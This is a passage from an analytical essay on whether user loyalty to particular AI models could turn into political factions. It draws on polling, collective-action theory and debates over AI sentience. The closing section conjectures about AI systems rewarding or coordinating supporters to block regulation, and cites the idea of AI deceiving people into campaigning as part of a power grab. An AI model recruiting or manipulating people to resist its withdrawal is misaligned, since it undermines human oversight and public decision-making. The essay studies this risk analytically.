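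Polling also suggests that most of Anthropic's supporters did not use Claude. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, found that 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. At most about one in ten American adults used Claude in February, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). Even if every Claude user had sided with Anthropic, nearly four in five of its supporters would not have used the model. The surge in downloads between the two surveys would reduce that share somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

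The people who left ChatGPT over the contract objected to OpenAI's conduct enough to give up a model that many of them had presumably found useful. Keep4o's supporters also distrusted OpenAI, but they wanted its model back. In Hirschman's terms, the boycotters chose exit, which was easy because another company offered something they considered good enough. Leaving would have been harder for someone deeply attached to ChatGPT, so attachment may have worked against the boycott.

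### How opinion of the dispute divided by party

A poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline, found Republicans divided over penalising Anthropic. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned it. ITIF (2026) reported that 50% of respondents called the penalties government overreach, while 35% considered them necessary for national security. Among Republicans who knew of the dispute, 44% called them necessary and 39% called them overreach. ITIF also reported that 56% of all respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

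Two weeks later, Republicans sided with Hegseth over Anthropic by 62% to 14% in the Change Research poll. Between 6 and 9 March, YouGov (2026) asked more generally whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools. Americans overall favoured the companies by 44% to 25%, but Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans |
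|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February | Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant is unconstitutional | 74% | 71% |
| ITIF | 25 February | Opposes using emergency laws to compel AI companies | 57% | 29% |
| YouGov | 6–9 March | AI companies should be able to restrict military use | 64% | 24% |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% |

Republicans and Democrats agreed about surveillance, one of the two issues on which Anthropic had refused to compromise. The gap between them was 28 points on compelling companies, 40 on military use and 64 when the question named Hegseth. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines", but its own figures show Republicans siding against it by more than four to one.

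A likely explanation is that many people took their view of the dispute from politicians they already trusted. Trump had denounced Anthropic by March, and respondents who knew nothing about Claude could still recognise Hegseth as a member of his government. The polls can't prove this, because they used different questions and samples, and Republicans may instead give more weight to national defence. A pollster could test this by describing the same dispute to two random groups and naming Hegseth to only one.

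*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the Trump administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary. If Republican voters were following their leaders, a settlement between Trump and Anthropic could quickly change their opinion of the company.

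### Whether the parties use and trust different systems

Political sorting means supporters of different parties come to prefer different things. With AI, they could differ in whether they use it at all, how much they trust the companies, or which system they choose.

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February and found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them, counting independents who lean towards each party. The gap is slightly larger at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans said they used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that gap may exist because Democrats and Republicans tend to have different jobs.

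Trust has become more partisan. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, while two years earlier the parties had not differed meaningfully. The share of Republicans who doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61%, while the share of Democrats who doubted it rose by 20 points to 74%. The change of party in the White House during that time probably explains more of this than anything about AI.

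Opinions of individual companies have also diverged by party, but not in the way the Pentagon dispute would suggest. In May 2026, Axios (2026) published its annual poll with Harris on the reputations of 100 well-known companies. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and that gap had been one point in 2024. Anthropic's scores differed by one point between the parties. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

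Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point in their opinion of Anthropic, which is surprising because Republicans had heavily opposed the company over military use in March. People may also judge a company by its products or public image, and many will have forgotten the dispute or never heard of it.

There is little data on which system each party's supporters use. An undated survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the platforms ranked in much the same order regardless of people's politics. The five-point difference is small, given that more than half of both groups use the same product. The survey doesn't show whether anyone switched for political reasons.

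The polls therefore show that trust and opinions about disputes split along political lines, but use of the systems hardly does. Even if use did split this way, that would not by itself show loyalty. If in five years most Democrats used Claude and most Republicans used Grok, they might have followed friends or news outlets, or disliked the other company's owner, and they could switch again if their party's view changed. To find loyalty, researchers would have to follow the same users through a dispute and see who kept using a system after their own party turned against it.

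Developers could make sorting more likely by building systems with different politics. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and singled out Grok as the exception to a general liberal lean. It warned that this lean makes models more likely to split along ideological lines. A person who chose a chatbot because it matched their politics would have a reason to defend it that GPT-4o's users seldom mentioned. They might see a restriction on it as an attack on people like themselves.

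### The restrictions on Grok

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, without the women's consent. Some of the pictures showed children. One analysis of 24 hours in early January counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but people could still make such pictures on Grok's own website and app.

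Three governments blocked the chatbot, each for less than a month.

| Country | Blocked | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January |

Malaysia restored access to Grok after X announced extra safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Other authorities investigated without blocking Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal inquiry into X on 12 January, California's attorney general announced an inquiry on 14 January, and police searched X's Paris offices in February. Canada's minister for AI said his government was not considering a ban on X.

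The best-known defenders of X were politicians and its owner, Elon Musk. When Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were on the table, including a ban, the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for American sanctions against Britain if it banned X. Musk said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. Both were defending a social network and the freedom to speak on it, and neither argued that Grok had a valuable character that its users would miss.

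This support came from one side of American politics and was directed against a foreign government, so it looks more like factional conflict than anything in the Keep4o campaign. But people would probably have defended X in the same way if the dispute had been about its moderation rules, and Musk had an obvious interest as its owner. Grok had no visible user movement comparable to Keep4o, perhaps because the blocks were short and most of its functions remained available. The organised campaign that formed, Get Grok Gone, asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

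British opinion of Grok was poor after the scandal. YouGov gives it an impression score of −22.4, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI companies. The score covers the whole public, most of whom don't use Grok, so Grok could still have had a small group of devoted users. Such a group would have found few allies, though.

### TikTok's appeal to its users

No developer in these disputes visibly used its model to rally users. TikTok had tried something similar with its video app in March 2024, when a U.S. House committee was about to vote on a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call their representative and helped them find the number. Callers, many of them teenagers, overwhelmed congressional offices.

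The committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 the same day, and the House passed it by 352 to 65 within a week. Some members said the calls had confirmed their fears about ByteDance's power to influence Americans. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok went offline for less than a day. Trump had tried to ban the app in his first term but had since gained a large following on it, and he then repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 the company transferred its American business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners.

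TikTok showed that a company can get its users to lobby lawmakers within hours, but the calls did not win the vote. The reprieve came from President Trump, who had his own reasons for wanting the app to survive. Users may have contributed indirectly, because their numbers made a ban politically unattractive, but it is impossible to separate their influence from Trump's change of mind.

A chatbot could appeal to its users more effectively than TikTok did. TikTok sent much the same notice to everyone, but a chatbot could explain to each user what a ban would mean for them, answer their doubts and draft a letter in their own style. Legislators could not easily dismiss such varied letters as a form campaign. If they learned that the chatbot had prompted and drafted the letters, however, they would have the same grounds for alarm as TikTok's critics.

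Developers can also use a model to calm its defenders. In February 2026, the #keep4o movement alleged that OpenAI had added an instruction for GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If so, OpenAI was using GPT-4o to make the case for its retirement to the users most attached to it, though this evidently did not persuade the campaigners.

### Keep4o's appeals to public authorities

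Keep4o's supporters, by contrast, wanted governments to intervene against a developer's decision. In the February press release, they asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate whether OpenAI had used talk of safety to cover a bait-and-switch, whether it had deliberately degraded older models to push people onto newer ones, and whether its staff had mocked users. Duchesne and Xu had already prepared their survey report partly for the justice departments of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

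The first two complaints are ordinary matters for a consumer regulator. If a regulator had found that OpenAI deceived subscribers, the result would more probably have been refunds or a penalty than GPT-4o's return, so many supporters might not have got what they wanted even if they had won. The complaint about mockery has no obvious legal remedy.

The movement also took its case to the United Nations, which invited written submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum post *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* describes a submission about Keep4o and credits it to Exybris. By this account, the submission argues that AI policy favours people with institutional backing, technical credentials and connections, and leaves out those who live with a company's decisions. The post applies this especially to older, disabled and neurodivergent people. Being listed in a database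 of submissions gave the movement some visibility, but it does not mean that any government endorsed the argument.

None of these bodies appears to have responded publicly.

These appeals partly meet one of the five tests for a faction, that a group presses public authorities. But rules on deception, notice and public participation would protect users of every company's models, including people who never liked GPT-4o. The appeals were not partisan either. The campaigners appealed to a Republican-led commission and a Republican-led committee, and cited in support the inquiry by Senator Warren, a Democrat. Neither party took up their cause, so nobody yet knows whether GPT-4o's defenders would divide by party if one did.

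## Arguments and forecasts about loyalty becoming faction

Keep4o is small and has no party behind it, but small groups sometimes win political fights against much larger ones. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a law gives 10,000 people $5,000 each and costs 100 million people $1 each. The law costs the public twice as much as it gives the beneficiaries, but every beneficiary has a good reason to lobby for it, and almost nobody else has a reason even to find out about it.

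Olson also explained why many groups with a shared interest never organise. If a campaign succeeds, members who did nothing benefit as much as those who contributed, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups can overcome this because each contribution makes a visible difference. Larger groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that only contributors receive, such as the insurance some unions offer their members.

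Keep4o mostly supports Olson's doubts about large groups. Its supporters cared far more about GPT-4o than other ChatGPT users did, but most of the model's daily users never signed the main petition. If OpenAI had kept the model, every subscriber could have used it, including those who had done nothing. Olson's theory explains less well why some organisers carried on for months after the retirement with little prospect of success. Perhaps they valued the company of other supporters, but counting any satisfaction as an incentive would make the theory impossible to disprove.

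The cost of keeping GPT-4o was concentrated too, because it fell on OpenAI, which also made the decision. Users would have a better chance if a legislature decided. A law requiring companies to keep each model available for two years would matter greatly to a few users and might raise everyone else's subscription slightly, so few members of the public would bother to oppose it. But the AI companies would, and they employ lobbyists.

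### How grievance and stigma bind a group

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, starts from the idea that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. In experiments in the early 1970s, Tajfel told schoolboys he had grouped them on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. He then had them divide money between anonymous members of both groups. The boys favoured their own group, and sometimes accepted less money for it to widen its lead over the other. People can evidently treat others as rivals without a real conflict of interest.

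According to the theory, members of a group that outsiders look down on will often leave it if they can. If they can't, and they think its low status is unfair and could change, they are more likely to fight for it. Contempt may also strengthen their identification with the group. Nyla Branscombe and colleagues found in 1999 that African Americans who saw more prejudice against them identified more strongly with their group, although this was a correlation in a survey.

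Some of this fits Keep4o. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, one user in Lai's sample wrote, "We are a family. We all want to live", perhaps speaking for the models as well. Supporters also felt that outsiders and some OpenAI staff looked down on them. But anyone can leave the group by switching to another model, and nobody has to know they ever belonged. This makes it likely that most people will drift away and a committed minority will stay, which is roughly what the petition and the later campaign suggest.

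Critics who ridicule AI companionship offend users of every system, and so could unite them. Tajfel's results suggest that rivalry between users of different systems would also be easy to start.

People need more than a sense of injustice to keep campaigning. In a 2008 review, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues found that people were more likely to take collective action if they identified with the group, felt it had suffered an injustice and believed acting together could work. After February 2026, Keep4o's supporters still identified with the group and felt wronged, but they had much less reason to believe they could win.

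Lai recommends that companies make it easier to leave, by offering archives, continued access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new one. In terms of social identity theory, this would make the group's boundaries more open. A company that wanted devoted defenders could instead stop users from taking their companion's memories elsewhere.

### Disagreement over whether AI systems are sentient

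Some researchers expect a much larger conflict over whether AI systems are sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. In 2024 Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, warned of "social ruptures" between people who believe AI is sentient and people who don't. The first group would see the second as cruelly exploiting AI, and the second would see the first as deluded. Birch's argument depends on the evidence staying unclear. A model trained on human writing has learned how sentient beings talk, so its claims of suffering don't settle much.

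Disagreement about sentience doesn't always cause deep social division. In 2022 Britain extended its animal sentience law to octopuses and crabs with little public conflict, after a review that Birch had led. However, the law demanded very little of people, and few of them were emotionally attached to these animals. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes that panels of ordinary citizens decide which precautions are proportionate while the science remains uncertain.

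The social scientist Lucius Caviola sets out the argument in more detail, beginning with *AI rights will divide us*. He expects experts to keep disagreeing about whether AI is sentient, while many people form strong bonds with the human-like companions that companies build to meet demand. Some AI systems may also ask for protection. Opposition could come from companies, which could lose trillions of dollars if AI workers owned themselves, and from people worried about safety, who might fear that giving AI more autonomy would disempower humanity.

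In *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, Caviola uses historical examples to consider how severe such a conflict could become. Before the American Civil War, moral views on slavery aligned with party, region and wealth. He thinks a civil war over AI rights is very unlikely, but that views on AI rights could similarly align with economic and political interests. Abortion has divided Americans without causing a civil war, though he suspects that some people will feel more strongly about an AI they know personally. Early efforts on behalf of AI attracted little support, including those of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said that a chatbot was sentient. Caviola thinks these efforts probably came too early, which is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any failed movement.

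Many people love their pets but pay little attention to animals in factory farms. Caviola expects something similar with AI, with companies keeping AI companions looking happy and neglecting systems that work out of sight. If so, devotion to one companion would not make a person a supporter of AI rights. But someone who believed that Claude was sentient would have reason to suspect the same of its competitors. A movement built on that belief would defend AI systems in general against people who wanted to use or restrict them, so it could be a faction without being loyal to any one model.

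In his 2026 chapter, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, Caviola adds that AI systems behave like people but work very differently inside, which makes agreement harder. He recommends designing systems that cause less moral confusion and making policy depend less on whether they are conscious.

In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) accept that the disagreement could be deep but argue that public deliberation can keep it from becoming a conflict. People can support the same policy for different reasons, or reach a compromise that gives each side something. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights is arguably a small example, because a user who misses a model, a researcher who wants to study it and someone worried about its welfare can all support the promise. Bales and Gabriel concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. It would be harder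 still if a government had to decide quickly whether to withdraw a dangerous system.

Some people who take AI welfare seriously are trying to avoid provoking conflict. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* warns that a campaign solely for AI's interests would provoke "human-focused factions". It favours preventing the creation of sentient systems for now, a goal that people with different concerns could share. Experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* generally preferred building institutions quietly to loud public campaigns, which they thought could backfire.

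### Suleyman on AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that the conflict doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he predicted that within two or three years developers could build systems that seemed conscious, mostly with existing technology. Such a system would have fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, a stable sense of self, apparent desires and the freedom to pursue its own goals. Some people would conclude that it could suffer, and would "be moved to defend their AIs and campaign on their behalf". He thinks nobody could easily prove them wrong, because consciousness can't be observed directly.

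In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that society "will fracture" between people who demand legal status for machines and people who want to protect human primacy. He wants developers to design AI systems that regularly remind users that the systems are not sentient. He also wants AI agents to have no legal personhood and no part in elections, including campaigning.

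Suleyman calls the arrival of seemingly conscious AI "inevitable" but also says that it will not happen by accident. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that making AI seem conscious is a design choice, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’*. Suleyman would presumably answer that somebody will choose to do it, since he thinks anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could.

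*Microsoft AI CEO’s “Seemingly Conscious AI Risk”*, a response to a later paper by Suleyman and Microsoft colleagues, points out that welfare rules for AI could cost Microsoft money. It also criticizes the paper for discussing the danger of wrongly treating AI as conscious but not the danger of wrongly denying that it is. The conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with Suleyman's recommendations, though it doesn't make him wrong about how people will react.

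Suleyman may also overestimate how much loyalty depends on believing that a model is conscious. Relatively few of Keep4o's demands concerned the model's welfare. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds* describes research by Caviola and colleagues in which people playing economic games refused to harm an AI even when they believed it was not conscious. Reminding users that a model has no feelings might therefore leave much of their attachment intact. It could even provoke protest, since users who valued GPT-4o's warmth disliked successors that seemed more guarded.

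### What experts forecast about digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, meaning computers capable of subjective experience. They answered in February and March 2025, months before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. For 2040, the median was 50% among specialists in AI research and policy but 15% among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

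Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040, and to describe the world ten years after its creation.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who will believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds will regularly claim, unprompted, to have good or bad experiences | 88% |
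| Chance that at least 10,000 will claim a right to legal protection from harm | 80% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 will claim civil rights | 70% |
| Share of digital minds that developers will have designed for social interaction with people | 10% |

A 60 to 40 split in public opinion would be enough for a serious conflict, but people can believe that digital minds exist without voting on the issue. Respondents expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm and little for full civil rights. They disagreed about whether digital minds' rights would become a major political issue within the decade. The threshold of 10,000 is also low, since there could be billions of digital minds.

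The last row suggests that most digital minds would have few human friends, although about a third of respondents expected the majority to have social roles. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds important. They also didn't ask whether people would be loyal to one system over another, so the survey is better evidence of a possible conflict over AI in general than of factions for particular models.

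*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes public views as still fluid but likely to harden soon, and argues that they will matter even if experts agree that current systems are probably not conscious. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) imagines a future in which AI is conscious but only a tiny minority recognises it. That minority could still cause serious conflict, and "may even align themselves with AI insurgents". They would then be a faction in the fullest sense, but the scenario assumes that AI systems are already in revolt.

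### Why loyalty to one model may stay weak

There are also good reasons to expect loyalty to particular models to fade before it becomes politically important.

| Obstacle | Why it weakens loyalty now | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetimes | Companies often replace a model before a movement can grow around it | An identity that continues from one version to the next |
| Close substitutes | Most users find another model good enough | Years of memories that users cannot take elsewhere |
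| Developer control | One company can end access for everyone | Open weights |
| Few users | Most people who use a service have never chosen the model in dispute | A longer life for the model, or money to attract new users |
| Conflicting aims | Supporters want different things, such as access, weights, compensation or new rules | Money for a permanent organisation that can set priorities |

A lasting identity would probably make the most difference. A companion with one name, voice and history could keep its supporters for decades, much as ChatGPT's Standard Voice kept its defenders through changes of language model. But their loyalty would do less to protect any particular set of weights, because a company could replace the underlying model without protest if users didn't notice.

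Memory could strengthen or weaken loyalty to one system, depending on whether users can take it with them. If they can export their companion's memories, they can switch companies more easily. If the memories stay with the developer, leaving gets harder with every year of use. A retirement would then take away part of the user's own history, and more people might think the retirement worth fighting.

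Money would help a movement hire lawyers, rent computing capacity and pay staff to keep working after volunteers gave up. It would do less to create attachment, which comes from using the model. Money can also cause new disputes over who controls it.

Releasing GPT-4o's weights would remove the grievance behind Keep4o, since people who could run the model at home would have little reason to petition OpenAI. If a government then tried to ban the model, conflict would become more likely, because people who had kept copies would stand to lose those copies, rather than just an option in a menu, and would already have what they needed to resist.

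These conditions matter most in combination. A system with a ten-year history, private memories and its own supporters' organisation would be much harder to withdraw than GPT-4o was. *The GPT-4o Shock* predicts that robots will create even stronger attachment and make rules unenforceable sooner, but it offers no evidence from robots. Personalisation could make a movement less likely, because each unique companion would have only one devoted defender, though a proposed government rule that affected all companions could still bring their users together.

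### An example with four systems

Suppose four AI systems, A, B, C and D, each have the committed support of a different 10% of voters. The other 60% are not attached to any of them. Everyone votes, and a simple majority decides.

A proposal to limit all four systems starts with 40% of voters against it, so it needs more than 83% of the uncommitted voters to pass. A proposal to withdraw only A starts with 10% against it, and its chances depend on what the backers of B, C and D do.

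| Proposal | Certain to oppose | Certain to support | Share of remaining voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit all four | 40% | None | More than 83% |
| Withdraw A, and rivals' backers want it gone | 10% | 30% | More than 33% |
| Withdraw A, and rivals' backers vote like everyone else | 10% | None | More than 56% |
| Withdraw A, and rivals' backers defend it | 40% | None | More than 83% |

If 60% of uncommitted voters support each of these proposals, the common limit gets only 36% of the total vote and fails. A proposal to withdraw A gets 66% if the backers of B, C and D also vote for it. If the backers of each withdrawn system then lose interest and vote like the uncommitted, withdrawing B gets 62%, C 58% and D 54%. Voters who rejected a limit on all four systems could therefore remove them one at a time.

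Factions formed around particular models would be bad for safety as well as for the users. A rule covering every system, such as a requirement to test for harm to vulnerable people, might be the best policy and still fail. A government could then find it easier to remove the system with the fewest defenders than to regulate the most dangerous one.

Backers who expected this would have a reason to defend one another. If all four groups agreed to oppose any withdrawal, each system would be as safe as if 40% of voters backed it. The agreement would be fragile, because each group might be tempted to let a rival system be withdrawn and win over its users. The little evidence available favours solidarity. A defender of Gemini 2.5 Pro treated Keep4o as an ally, and some employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic against the Pentagon.

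Users' response to a limit also depends on why they are loyal. People who mainly want their system to beat its rivals may accept a limit on all systems, because it leaves their relative positions unchanged. Rivalry also makes a single system easier to withdraw. People who want their companion to stay exactly as it is will object to a limit even if it applies to every system, which makes a common limit harder to pass.

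Other assumptions change the result as well:

- Many people use several chatbots. If each committed voter defended two of the four systems, total opposition to the common limit would be 20%, and it would need just under 63% of the remaining voters.
- Committed people may be more likely to vote. If all of them voted but only half of the others did, they would cast 57% of the votes and could block the limit by themselves.
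- A mild limit might not bother most backers. If only a quarter of each group opposed it and the rest voted like the uncommitted, it would pass with 54%.

The size of the groups matters most. Even if all 900,000 people in the highest estimate of GPT-4o's daily users had been American voters, they would have been about 0.5% of the country's registered voters. Four separate groups of that size would total 2%, and a common limit would need support from only 51% of the other voters. In the example, loyalty to AI systems is about twenty times as common as in that very generous estimate. Smaller groups could still decide a close election, but only if the issue determined how they voted.

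### If a system could reward or coordinate its supporters

What follows is conjecture, since there is no known case of an AI system that pays or directs a political following.

A system that could reward its supporters would be able to get around Olson's free-rider problem. It could give extra use, better service or money to people who wrote to a legislator, but not to people who did nothing. Human organisers often don't know who has helped, but an assistant that drafted the letters would be able to identify those people. The developer could also set up such a scheme, in which case the system would not need goals of its own.

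Coordination might matter more than rewards. People often stay out of a campaign because they doubt that others will join, and a system in contact with all its users could tell them how many had already committed. It could also direct them to the few districts where their votes could change the result. In the four-system example, a mutual defence agreement would cut support for withdrawing A from 66% to 36% without changing anyone's opinion of A. If the systems also won over one in ten uncommitted voters, a common limit would need support from nearly 93% of the rest to pass.

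Human organisations can already do some of this. A trade association could arrange the same agreement among four developers, and companies often ask customers to lobby for them. An AI system could also tailor its appeal to each supporter, and systems might coordinate with one another. Suleyman describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that reported more than a million agents within days of its launch, where some discussed what happens when their servers shut down. He regards this as imitation of human writing, and such talk falls far short of organising voters.

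In *AI rights will divide us*, Caviola raises the possibility that some AI systems would deceive people into campaigning for AI rights as part of a plan to take power. A ban on campaigning by AI, as Suleyman proposes, would make open efforts easier to stop. It would be hard to enforce when a user asked for help with a letter, because the system might have suggested writing it.

A developer could switch off a model that started recruiting supporters. Open-weights copies would escape that control, but they would need some way to find and trust one another. Supporters who joined for the rewards might leave when the payments stopped, or switch to a rival system that offered more.
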